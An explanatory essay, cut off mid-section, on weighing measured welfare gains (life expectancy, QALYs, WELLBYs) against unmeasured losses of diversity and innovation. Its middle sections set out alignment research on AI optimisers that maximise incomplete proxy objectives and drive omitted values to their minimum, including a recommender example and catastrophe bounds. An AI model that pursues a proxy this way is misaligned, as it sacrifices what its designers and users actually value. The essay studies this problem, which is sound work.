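# Weighing measurable welfare gains against unmeasured losses of diversity and innovation

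## What is being traded, and why is only one side measured?

Governments, health services and charities often choose between options by comparing numbers: how long people live, how healthy or satisfied they are, how likely a disaster is. A number that measures how well people fare is called a welfare metric. Some options raise these numbers but reduce the variety of ways in which people live, the number of things they try and the rate at which they invent. How to weigh such gains against such losses is a question in welfare economics and moral philosophy, and it comes up at every scale from a hospital budget to the long-term future of humanity. Analysts can model the gains, but most of the losses have no figure or get one only decades later, so an option can rank first because the comparison leaves out some of its losses.

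### A uniform plan and a varied arrangement

Suppose a country has a life expectancy of 80 years, and its health ministry can choose between two plans. Under the uniform plan, it identifies today's best practice in every field of medicine and requires every hospital to follow it. Life expectancy rises at once to 81, but fewer hospitals try alternatives, so later improvement slows from 0.20 to 0.18 years of life expectancy per calendar year. Under the varied plan, hospitals keep working in different ways, and life expectancy starts at 80 and keeps rising by 0.20 years per calendar year.

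The figures are invented, as is the assumption that uniformity slows improvement, but the figures are realistic in size. *Why is life expectancy in England and Wales 'stalling'?* (Hiam, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier gain for women in England of one year of life expectancy every five years, or 0.20 years per year. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* (Steel, Bauer-Staeb and colleagues, 2025) puts the average gain across 16 European countries and the four UK nations at 0.23 years per year from 1990 to 2011 and 0.15 from 2011 to 2019.

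A one-year jump in life expectancy would show up in national statistics almost immediately, but a difference of 0.02 years per calendar year, about one week, would be very hard to detect. For Iceland, a small country with good records, Steel and colleagues estimate an improvement of 0.18 years per year in 2011–19, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 0.09 to 0.26, which is more than eight times as wide as the difference in the example. Smoothing the data helps only in part. When the UK's Office for National Statistics looked for the point at which mortality trends had changed, it used overlapping periods to damp short-term fluctuations, and this made the exact date of the change harder to determine.

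Finding the cause of such a difference would be even harder. The European slowdown after 2011 averaged 0.08 years per year, four times the difference in the example, and researchers still disagree about what caused it. McCartney and Walsh (2025), in *Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities*, blame austerity, meaning cuts in public spending or increases in taxes after the 2007–08 financial crash. They argue that no single disease can explain a change that affected almost all causes of death at once. Steel and colleagues name cardiovascular disease as the main cause and point to underlying risk factors such as diet and body weight. The two accounts are partly compatible, since economic policy can affect cardiovascular health. But Murphy, Luy and Torrisi (2019), in *Stalling of mortality in the United Kingdom and Europe*, found no clear evidence for any explanation or combination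 of explanations, and noted that the Netherlands, France and Germany had similar trends with less austerity. McCartney and Walsh reply that Germany did pursue austerity between 2012 and 2017. Murphy (2022), in *Slowdown in mortality improvement in the past decade*, compared the United States with the United Kingdom and also thought the usual explanations, including austerity, were unlikely to account for the slowdown.

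A ministry that had adopted the uniform plan would face the same dispute over a much smaller effect, and it could not compare its results with those of a closely matched country that had kept the varied arrangement.

### How analysts build the measured side

The usual headline figure is period life expectancy. Our World in Data's *Period versus cohort measures* (2023) explains the calculation with 1,000 imaginary infants. If this year's death rate for infants is 5 per 1,000, 995 of them reach the age of one. The demographer applies this year's death rate for one-year-olds to those 995, does the same for every later age, and averages the years lived. Statistics Netherlands (CBS)'s *Life expectancy* describes the result as the average age that newborns would reach if progress in health care and medical knowledge stalled from that year onwards. In the example, the standard statistic therefore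 includes the full jump to 81 but by definition excludes the pace of later improvement.

Cohort life expectancy is the average lifespan that people born in a given year actually have. It includes later progress, but demographers must wait until nearly everyone in the cohort has died or fill the gap with forecasts. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) used forecasts for people born between 1939 and 2000. They expect substantially slower gains than earlier generations had, with more than half of the slowdown linked to trends in deaths under age five.

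Quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, are years of life multiplied by a weight for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. A 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes how the weight is calculated. Patients rate themselves on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. An algorithm converts the five ratings into a weight that reflects how the public values different states of health, with negative weights for states the public considers worse than death. In POST's hypothetical example, a patient would live three years at a weight of 0.61 without treatment, which is 1.83 QALYs. With treatment, she would live five years at 0.97, which is 4.85 QALYs, a gain of 3.02.

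The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on what the English health service should fund, compares the cost of each extra QALY with a threshold. In April 2026 the UK government raised that threshold from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000, partly to make the country more attractive for innovation and investment. A patient's QALY count doesn't include future innovation, so the government allowed for it by raising the price that NICE will accept.

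Other metrics start from people's own reports. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) describes how the ONS asks people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10, and also asks whether the things they do feel worthwhile and how happy and how anxious they felt the day before. The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* defines a wellbeing-adjusted life-year, or WELLBY, as one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. HM Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000. According to its *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper*, this is the centre of a range. Officials based the lower end on the existing value of a QALY and the upper end on evidence of what people would pay for greater life satisfaction.

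A WELLBY covers more than health, but it still rests on a view of what is good for people. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2021) points out in *Weighing the Costs and Benefits of Public Policy* that, on some theories, certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. One of her possible examples is direct contact with different ways of life. People could lose that contact without any change in their life satisfaction.

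Suffering needs its own measures. *How to quantify global human suffering?*, an account of a pilot survey by the organisation OPIS, notes that neither the QALY nor the WELLBY measures it directly. Macchia and colleagues (2025) analysed two international surveys, one with more than two million respondents, and found that the usual components of subjective wellbeing are imperfect stand-ins for physical pain. The polling company Gallup combines answers about pain, worry, stress and similar experiences into a Negative Experience Index, which stood at 31 for 2025. Another approach, used by health researchers, starts from diagnoses. A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* listed 20 conditions that cause serious health-related suffering and gave each a weight for palliative care need. *Trends in place of death in Peru, 2017–2024* applies these weights to death certificates, using the highest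 weight among the conditions on each person's certificate. This gives a national estimate of need, but it cannot distinguish a patient in agony from one with the same diagnosis and good pain relief.

Collapse risk is the probability, per year or per century, that a civilisation loses most of its population or capacities. If the annual risk is a constant h, the probability of surviving t years is (1 − h)^t, because the civilisation has to survive each year in turn. With h at 0.1 per cent, a civilisation has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. If h doubles, those chances fall to 82 and 14 per cent.

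The arithmetic is easy, but h is an estimate and often a judgement. Demographers calculate infant mortality from millions of births. Nobody has a sample of global civilisations with known fates, so analysts reason from smaller disasters, model particular threats, or ask experts for a number. There is also no particular reason for h to stay constant for centuries. Collapse risk belongs on the measured side of the comparison because it usually comes with a figure, but that figure deserves much less confidence than a life expectancy.

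### What analysts can count on the other side

Losses of diversity can be at least partly measured, using well-developed indices, many of them from ecology. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, separates diversity into three components: how many kinds there are, how evenly the items are spread among them, and how much the kinds differ.

Hill numbers, a family of indices with the name of the ecologist Mark Hill, cover the number of kinds and their evenness. A Hill number is an effective number: it gives the number of equally common kinds that would be as diverse as the actual mix. If pᵢ is the share of kind i, a widely used version is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Rao–Stirling diversity brings in dissimilarity as well. It is the sum of (1 − sᵢⱼ)pᵢpⱼ over all pairs of kinds, where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of kinds i and j on a scale from 0 to 1. This equals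 the average difference between two items that someone picks at random. Suppose that the hospitals in the example treat strokes in four ways:

| Mix of treatments | Number of kinds | Effective number | Rao–Stirling diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each, nothing in common | 4 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, nothing in common | 4 | 1.8 | 0.27 |
| 25% each, every pair 80% alike | 4 | 4.0 | 0.15 |

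A plain count does not distinguish the three mixes. The effective number drops when one treatment dominates, but it is the same for four distinct treatments as for four near-copies. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), a paper on similarity-based indices, criticises Hill numbers for this. Hill numbers also require a choice of order, and higher orders give less weight to rare kinds. For the second row of the table, order 0 gives 4, order 1 gives 1.8 and order 2 gives 1.4. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, warns against relying too heavily on a single number and plots a profile across the orders.

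Dissimilarity is also difficult to measure. Van Dam imagines three industries with three occupations each. In one version, all three industries share one occupation, for a total of seven. In another, each pair shares a different occupation, for a total of six. Every pair of industries is equally similar in both versions, so Rao–Stirling diversity is 4/15 in both, although the first economy contains more kinds of work. Van Dam's own index uses the overlap across the whole set and gives the first economy 2.08 and the second 1.89. But any such index depends on the features the analyst chooses to compare. It also covers only kinds that already exist, and a high score is no evidence that the rare ones are any good.

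Innovation, the creation and spread of new ideas, products, practices or institutions, has no comparable index, so researchers use proxies. Patent counts cover only inventions that somebody thought worth protecting by law. They rarely include a better ward routine or a new kind of school, and in a simple count a trivial patent counts as much as a major one. Research spending measures effort, but much research finds nothing, while a useful improvement by a nurse may cost almost nothing. Productivity, the output an economy gets from its labour and other inputs, is closer to a measure of results. However, it also changes with the business cycle and education, may take many years to reflect an invention, and leaves out most things that have no market price. If hospitals under the uniform plan stopped improvising, all three figures might barely change.

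Diversity, experimentation and innovation are also different things. Experimentation means trying an option whose result is uncertain, partly in order to learn from it. A country where every region keeps its own old customs is diverse but may not experiment at all. A health service that treats all its patients alike can still run trials of new drugs, and if most of those trials fail, it experiments a lot but innovates little. A successful innovation can reduce diversity once everybody has adopted it. The fall from 0.20 to 0.18 in the example therefore depends on the plan discouraging trials as well as creating uniformity, and a ministry that kept a budget for trials might avoid some of the loss.

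### Why the losses go unmeasured

Sometimes a loss is unmeasured because nobody has collected the data. A country's statistical office may not have recorded how many ways its hospitals treat strokes, but a survey could find out. Offices do add new questions over time. The ONS, for example, added its four wellbeing questions to its Annual Population Survey only in April 2011. These losses are the easiest to deal with, at least in principle, because measuring them takes only money and time.

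A survey can't measure a loss that appears only later, or that consists of something never created. If nobody invents a treatment, there are no patients to survey and no price to record. People who die for lack of it are counted under their disease, and nothing in the statistics connects their deaths to a ministry's decision thirty years earlier. Researchers can sometimes estimate such a loss by comparing places that made different choices, but a plan that applies everywhere leaves no such places to compare.

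Even when the facts are clear, there may also be no agreed unit of value. A linguist can count the languages that have disappeared from a region but cannot state the loss in QALYs. Thoma regards this as a problem of reasonable disagreement rather than missing information, and she shows that it arises even for harms that already have a unit. In one of her cases, a policy-maker for ten million people must choose between giving everyone an extra 0.002 per cent risk of losing 30 WELLBYs and giving one thousand people an extra 10 per cent risk of the same loss. The expected loss is 6,000 WELLBYs in the first option and 3,000 in the second, but Thoma sees an intuitive case for the first because it spreads the risk. An analyst who reports only the total has therefore already taken a side on whether the spread of risk matters.

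She recommends giving the public and its representatives several metrics and stating openly the value judgements behind each. This keeps more of the losses in view but doesn't settle the choice. Where the loss eventually shortens lives, a break-even calculation can show how large it must be to cancel the gain. Whether people also lose something when hospitals or towns become alike, even if no one dies sooner, depends on whether variety has value in itself.

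## Why does an optimiser give up what its objective leaves out?

An optimiser is anything that searches for the option with the highest score, such as a computer program, a purchasing department or a ministry with a target. Nobody can write down everything that matters, so an optimiser usually works with a measurable substitute, called a proxy objective. An omitted attribute is anything of value that the proxy objective leaves out. If the health ministry in the example ranked its two plans by next year's life expectancy, the omitted attributes would include the variety of hospital practice and the pace of later improvement.

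People often leave things out of an objective for reasons other than oversight. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objectives of AI systems with contracts, which are nearly always incomplete. Drafters can't foresee every circumstance, or they find it too expensive to spell everything out. They leave out some things because no court could verify them, and they may leave other gaps on purpose, planning to renegotiate once they know more.

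Attributes that the objective leaves out often take up money, time, space or attention. An optimiser gains nothing by reducing these attributes as such, but it can raise its score by moving the resources they use to whatever the score covers.

This problem is related to Goodhart's law, usually stated as the principle that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure (Neth, 2026, *Against Proxy Optimization*). *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) opens with a case from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared the plague paid a reward for every dead rat. People can deliver more dead rats without reducing the number of live ones, so the count can stop reflecting what the officials wanted. But an omitted attribute can suffer even if the measure stays accurate. Under the uniform plan, life expectancy really does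 rise to 81, but something that life expectancy doesn't cover is lost.

### A recommender with four attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a mathematical model to work out when optimising an incomplete objective does harm. Their example is a recommender, a program that decides which posts or videos each user sees. Its designers care about advertising revenue (R), the quality of users' engagement (E), the diversity of the content (D) and the wellbeing of the community (W). True utility, the score that covers everything the designers care about, is R + E + D + W.

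Attention and screen space are limited, so the model requires that R² + E² + D² + W² be at most 100. Because the attributes are squared, each extra unit of an attribute uses up more of the 100 than the one before. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses up 3, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses up 15. The best feasible state therefore has 5 of each attribute and a true utility of 20.

Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community wellbeing is extremely hard. The designers give the program a proxy objective that includes only revenue and engagement quality. The program starts from a chronological or random ranking, which has high diversity and wellbeing.

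To put numbers on this, let the starting state be R = 2, E = 2, D = 6 and W = 7, for a true utility of 17. The squares total 93, so a little of the limit is still free. Assume also that the program raises revenue and engagement quality equally, and that diversity and wellbeing shrink in proportion to each other. When they have fallen to a fraction λ of their starting values, 100 − 85λ² remains for the other two, and true utility is √(200 − 170λ²) + 13λ. This gives the following path:

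| Stage | R | E | D | W | Proxy (R + E) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 17.0 |
| Free capacity used up | 2.7 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 18.5 |
| D and W at 77% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| D and W at 50% | 6.3 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 19.0 |
| D and W at 25% | 6.9 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 17.0 |
| D and W at zero | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

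At first, optimisation helps. The program uses up the free capacity without reducing diversity or wellbeing, then starts trading those two for revenue and engagement quality. The designers would have approved of these early trades, since revenue and engagement quality were scarce while diversity and wellbeing were plentiful. True utility peaks just below 20, and further trades of the same kind lower it. When diversity is down to 1.5, the program gains only about 0.2 units of revenue for each unit of diversity it gives up. It still makes the trade, because the added revenue raises the proxy and the lost diversity doesn't lower it.

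Anyone who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout. From its peak to the final state, true utility falls by 29 per cent, while the proxy rises by 41 per cent.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran their example with every possible pair of attributes in the proxy, and true utility eventually fell below its starting level each time, so the result doesn't depend on choosing revenue and engagement quality. The number of attributes matters more. If the proxy is the sum of j of the four attributes and none can fall below zero, the final true utility is 10√j, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. In this example, measuring a third attribute would recover more than half of the utility lost by measuring only two.

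### The two theorems

The general model has L attributes instead of four, and a state s is a list of their values. True utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute is always better. A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C measures resource use and is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ, the lowest value it can take. The proxy covers fewer than L attributes and is continuous and strictly increasing in each of those. Over time, the optimiser brings the proxy to its highest feasible value, or raises it without limit if there is no highest value.

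If the optimiser settles at a state s\*, every attribute k that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum, so s\*ₖ = bₖ (Theorem 1).

If the optimiser settled at a state where some omitted attribute was still above its floor, it could lower that attribute slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy. It could then raise the proxy by using those resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would therefore not be at its maximum, so the optimiser would not settle there. This argument holds for any search method, however few resources the omitted attribute was using.

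Ending at the floor isn't necessarily bad, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves note. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which it is. They call optimisation u-costly if it eventually brings true utility down to the level u or below. The theorem then makes two statements equivalent:

- For every u, the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact.
- For every u, every proxy of the kind described and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

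Compactness here means, roughly, that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either is infeasible or has true utility below u. If this holds, optimising any incomplete proxy can reduce true utility to any level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The condition holds, for example, when every attribute has diminishing returns. More exactly, three assumptions are together sufficient. First, as an attribute grows, the benefit of a little more of it, divided by the resource cost of that increase, never rises and tends towards zero. Second, total benefit and total cost are the sums of each attribute's separate benefits and costs. Third, the cost of an extra unit never drops below some fixed positive amount.

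### How far the theorems reach

The first of Neth's two objections to Theorem 2 is that it guarantees harm only if an omitted attribute can fall low enough, and in a real case it may not be able to. In Neth's example, the two attributes are happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative. True utility is x + y, and the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An optimiser that maximises happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, so true utility is about 4.25. This is a drop from 6 if it started at (3, 3), but a rise from 4 if it started at (2, 2), even though all the beauty has disappeared.

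The recommender has the same feature. Its sum of squares increases with an attribute only while that attribute is positive, so the worked case needs a floor of zero. With that floor, true utility can't end below 14.1, so a recommender that started at (2, 2, 3, 3), with a true utility of 10, would end with a higher true utility.

Neth's second objection is that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, then for a low enough u every feasible state counts as good enough, and the set of such states stretches downwards without end. But an optimiser can still do harm when that harm has a limit. The theorem's condition is therefore too weak, because it doesn't ensure that harm occurs, and also too strong, because it excludes cases where harm can occur.

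Neth proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility keeps at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Theorem 1 then implies that maximising the proxy can't give the best result. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. In that case, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing would have. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, so it also applies when utility has a lower limit.

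Applied strictly, Actual Balance narrowly fails in the worked case. A recommender with no diversity could still reach a true utility of 17.3, slightly more than the 17 it started with, if it had equal amounts of the other three attributes. But the harm still occurs, because the proxy leaves out two attributes and drives both to zero, which caps true utility at 14.1.

Neth also defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the difference in true utility between the best feasible state and the state that maximises the proxy, which is 20 − 14.1 = 5.9 for the recommender. Actual proxy loss is the difference between the starting state and that same final state, which is 17 − 14.1 = 2.9. Ideal proxy loss is the most utility worth giving up to learn the true utility function and maximise that instead, so it helps in deciding whether to invest in better measurement.

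Whether Actual Balance holds for a given omitted attribute is partly a value judgement. Someone who would accept complete uniformity in medicine in return for ten more years of life must reject Actual Balance for the variety of hospital practice, at least if those ten years are feasible, while someone who thinks no gain in lifespan could make up for losing all variety must accept it. The mathematics can be used to work out what follows from each view, but not to decide between them. Theorem 1 and Neth's results also describe only where optimisation ends, not how long it takes to get there, so a ministry might be on the rising part of the curve for decades.

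### Concentration when nothing is missing

Maximising an objective can eliminate variety even if the objective includes everything of value. This happens when the objective is linear, meaning that each unit of resources put into an option adds as much to the score as the one before.

If one treatment for an illness gives each patient 10 QALYs and another gives 9.9, then giving the first to a share x of patients produces an average of 10x + 9.9(1 − x), or 9.9 + 0.1x. This is highest at x = 1, so the first treatment goes to everyone, even though an even split would give 9.95 QALYs per patient, only half a per cent less. Because the objective is linear, a gap of 0.001 QALYs would produce the same result.

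A concave objective has diminishing returns, so the first resources put into an option add more than later ones. Suppose two options have values of 10 and 9.9, and each contributes its value times the square root of its share of the resources. If the first option's share is x, the total is 10√x + 9.9√(1 − x). The total is highest, at 14.07, when the shares are in proportion to the squares of the values, which gives the first option about 50.5 per cent and the second 49.5 per cent. Giving everything to the first option would yield only 10. If the values were 10 and 5, the weaker option would still get 20 per cent.

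Which objective is correct depends on whether returns diminish as more patients receive the same treatment. If the first treatment helps every patient equally, however many others receive it, the linear calculation is right and using the second treatment reduces total health. Returns diminish if, for instance, the two treatments suit different patients, or if heavy use of one antibiotic makes bacteria resistant to it. An analyst who adds up average QALYs assumes, perhaps without noticing, that nothing of this kind happens. The same arithmetic, applied to kinds of life, leads to an ethical argument about worlds of identical lives.

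The recommender's loss of true utility also depends on diminishing returns. If the limit applied to the sum of the four attributes instead of their squares, say R + E + D + W ≤ 20, a program that maximised revenue and engagement quality would still reduce the other two to zero. But true utility would be at its maximum of 20, because each unit of diversity given up would allow one more unit of revenue.

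### Objectives that include everything but get it wrong

If omission is the problem, a natural answer is to put every attribute into the objective. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives of this kind, called tradeoff proxies. A tradeoff proxy increases with every attribute that people care about and differs from true utility only in the rates at which it exchanges one attribute for another.

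The result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where raising any attribute means lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the set of feasible states is bounded, the worst a tradeoff proxy can do is lead to the worst state on the frontier. In symbols, a tradeoff proxy that brings true utility to η or below exists if and only if U(s\*) ≤ η for some s\* on the frontier. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant and aims for both many meals and satisfied customers. Some objectives that increase with both would still lead it to maximise meals and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

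For the recommender, the worst states on the frontier have 10 of one attribute and none of the others. Their true utility is 10, compared with 14.1 when the objective leaves out two attributes. A weighted sum of all four attributes can come close to this worst case. If revenue has a weight of 10 and the other three have a weight of 1 each, the optimum is roughly 9.9 for revenue and 1 for each of the others, and true utility is 12.8. An objective that covers everything with badly wrong weights can therefore do worse than one that covers half of what matters with the right weights. A welfare metric that gives diversity only a token weight would do little to protect it.

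The frontier also limits the damage. The worst state for the recommender, with zero of everything, isn't on the frontier, so no tradeoff proxy leads there. Cross and colleagues find that a tradeoff proxy can reach the worst possible outcome only when the set of feasible states has an unusual shape, with one state that is neither better nor worse than any other on every attribute. They call such cases possible but not very natural.

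An objective can be right about most states and still lead an optimiser to the worst one. At a railway junction with two switches, people might value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last causes a crash. An objective that matches the first three values but gives the crash a value of 1 is right for three of the four settings, yet an optimiser would choose the crash. If people regard no state as perfect, a single wrong value is enough to make the worst state look best, whether there are four states or a million.

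These are all proofs that bad objectives exist. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that such objectives are likely, and that some of their constructions are artificial. For example, nobody designing a railway would give a crash the highest score. The restaurant case is easier to imagine in practice, because people who agree that both lifespan and variety matter may still disagree by a factor of ten about how much.

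An objective can also go wrong by rewarding a means as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a system that can reach a large reward M only by passing through an intermediate stage with a reward of −1. After collecting M, it must wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose a proxy objective instead gives the intermediate stage a small positive reward, M/20. If M is 100 and the wait lasts about 100 steps, staying at that stage forever earns 5 per step under the proxy, while going on to the real goal earns about 1. The optimiser therefore stays, and the true result is −1 per step, the worst available. The same mistake can occur in research. Clinical trials are expensive and worth running mainly for the treatments they lead to, so a health service that scored its laboratories on the number of trials in progress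 might encourage them to keep trials running indefinitely.

### Teachers, mechanics and weak rewards

Economists studied a version of this problem in people long before it came up for AI. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how an employer should reward someone who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise the result: the best reward for the measured task must account for the effort it draws away from the unmeasured one. An employer may do better with a weaker reward for results, or with none at all.

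Holmström and Milgrom give the example of a teacher whose pupils' test scores are easier to measure than their progress in creative problem-solving. If her pay depends on the scores, she has a reason to spend more time on test practice and less on the rest, so a fixed salary may serve her pupils better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also report a case from George Baker and co-authors (1994), in which a garage pays its mechanics for completed repairs, giving them a reason to tell customers that their cars need repairs when they don't.

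The best reward can lie between nothing and the maximum, as an example with invented figures shows. Let the benefit to pupils be the square root of the hours their teacher spends on test practice plus the square root of the hours she spends on problem-solving. On a fixed salary she prepares for eight hours a week, four on each, and the benefit is 2 + 2 = 4. With a modest bonus for test scores, she works ten hours, eight of them on test practice. The benefit rises to 2.83 + 1.41 = 4.24, because the gain from her extra hours outweighs the loss from dividing her time less evenly. With a large bonus she works 10.2 hours, 9.6 of them on test practice, and the benefit falls to 3.10 + 0.77 = 3.87, even though test scores have improved with each increase in the bonus.

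If the modest bonus had not persuaded her to work longer, it would only have distorted how she used her eight hours, and the fixed salary would have been best. Whether a target helps therefore depends on how much extra effort it produces and how strongly the tasks compete for the same hours, so the multitask result is not a general argument against targets.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for every box she carries across a room and doesn't mention a vase that later appears in her path. She walks around the vase because, if she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage, get a bad reputation or feel guilty. Law and custom fill the gap in her contract, but a robot given the same terms as its objective would ignore the vase.

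This protection helps explain why institutions with crude targets don't usually destroy everything those targets leave out. But it works best for losses that people recognise as somebody's fault. When a hospital adopts the same protocol as its neighbours, no patient can sue it for making the country's medicine less varied, and its managers may have no reason to feel guilty.

### When omission does little harm

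Sometimes pursuing a measured attribute also produces an omitted one. If users stayed longer on a site with varied content, a program that maximised revenue would keep the content varied without any instruction to do so. A campaign against smoking that aims only at longer lives also spares people years of illness. The theorems' assumption that C strictly increases in every attribute excludes such cases, because more diversity then always uses up resources that could have gone to revenue. Anyone who applies the model to a real decision therefore has to show that the measured and unmeasured attributes compete.

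An optimiser can also lose benefits that used to be by-products of its objective. Neth points out that a correlation between two features may disappear once an optimiser optimises for one of them. Varied content may go together with high revenue among the rankings a site has tried so far, but the ranking with the highest revenue could still be monotonous. A correlation in past data is good evidence about options similar to past ones, but much weaker evidence about extreme options.

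Slack is another reason why leaving something out of the objective may be harmless. In the worked case, true utility first rose from 17 to 18.5 without any loss of diversity or wellbeing because part of the limit was unused. An organisation with idle staff, empty rooms or wasteful procedures can likewise improve its measured results for a while without giving up anything else. But a good optimiser uses up slack first, so early success is a poor guide to later results.

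Outside events and limits on the optimiser's control can also protect omitted attributes. A ministry doesn't decide everything that happens on a ward, and doctors may go on improvising whatever the rules are. Neth accepts that this can stop an optimiser from reducing omitted attributes to their minimum, but considers it unwise to rely on it.

Weak optimisation is perhaps the most common protection. If the recommender had stopped when diversity and wellbeing were at 77 per cent of their original levels, the incomplete proxy would have produced an almost perfect result. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy is still rising at that point and nobody can observe true utility directly. Neth adds that the effects may come late and that other causes may hide them, much as researchers still disagree about why gains in life expectancy slowed in Europe after 2011. Possible remedies include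 limiting optimisation and regularly revising the objective.

How weak is weak enough depends on how many outcomes the optimiser can bring about. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turn this into a condition that is separate from omission. They ask how much information about the designer's wishes an objective must contain before a very capable AI system can safely maximise it. Their answer is a lower bound:

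information ≥ (1/p) × d

For any particular outcome, there is some chance that a capable system could bring it about in an environment the designer doesn't know in advance, and p is the highest such chance. The other quantity, d, grows with the gap between the designer's threshold for safety and the result of maximising an arbitrary objective. Dividing by p is necessary because any one safe outcome the designer describes will probably turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs a long list of about 1/p alternatives.

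For example, if the safety threshold is 0.5 and the result of an arbitrary objective is 0.01, on a scale where 1 is the best, then d is about 2.3 bits. If even the most attainable outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance, the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about what the designer wants. With less, maximising it leads on average to a result below the threshold, even though random or very simple behaviour would have been safe.

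The bound assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other, but real values are related. If people dislike uniform hospitals in one county, they will probably dislike them in the next, so a short description can cover a great many outcomes. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes form groups with the same value, and argue that the requirement could still be very large. But this version also assumes that knowing one group's value doesn't help predict another's, and the figures can't be used to estimate how much a health ministry needs to specify.

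They also prove a theorem they call Goldilocks' law. However little information an objective can contain, some objective within that limit does better than an uninformed policy when optimised to some restricted degree. This requires only that some of the policies that looked equally good beforehand are in fact better than others. The theorem supports using imperfect metrics in moderation, but it doesn't identify the right amount of optimisation in any real case.

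A ministry that compares two plans once is a weak optimiser by this standard, because it considers only options that somebody has already drawn up, and most of those resemble what hospitals do now. It optimises harder if it repeats the comparison every year in every field of medicine and always keeps the higher-scoring option. Each decision may then give up only a little variety for a real gain in health, as the recommender did in its early steps, so no single decision will look like the one that went too far.

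## What is lost when a society stops experimenting?

If a society always follows the best practice it knows, its welfare metrics will usually look better in the short run than if some people try alternatives. Most untested alternatives turn out worse, and their failures lower the metrics immediately. The benefits of a success may come only decades later, to people the comparison doesn't include. The case for experimenting therefore depends on what trials can teach, how valuable that knowledge is, and who bears the losses.

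### Mill's experiments of living

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic argument for letting people experiment. Mill argued that a society benefits from having different opinions because people are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths. For the same reason, he thought there should be different "experiments of living", and that people should find out what each way of life is worth by practising it.

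Mill accepted that custom is evidence and thought it absurd to live as though nobody had learned anything before, but he saw limits to what it can teach. Earlier generations' experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misread it. They may also have found a rule that suits most people but not someone with an unusual character or circumstances. That person can hardly discover the misfit without trying something else, and a statistician who looks only at averages won't discover it either.

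He set several limits on the claim. He wrote that only a few people, compared with the whole of mankind, make experiments that would improve on established practice if others copied them. In his view, experimenters must act at their own risk, and society may restrain them if they harm others. He also meant the claim to apply to adults, and wanted the young to learn the established results of human experience first.

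Mill also noticed that a society can keep changing without being varied, as when fashions change twice a year but everyone changes together. Then, as under the uniform plan, nobody could compare the new practice with the old one.

His historical evidence is a sweeping contrast between a varied, improving Europe and a China he considered stationary, which is weak support for his argument. He also didn't estimate how often experiments must succeed to be worthwhile, but simple arithmetic can help with that.

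### What a trial costs and what it returns

Suppose standard practice gives people 80 years of life. An alternative has a 10 per cent chance of giving 85 years and a 90 per cent chance of giving 76. Its expected result is 0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × 76 = 76.9 years, so adopting it everywhere would shorten lives by 3.1 years on average. A health ministry that had to choose one practice for everyone and keep it should reject the alternative.

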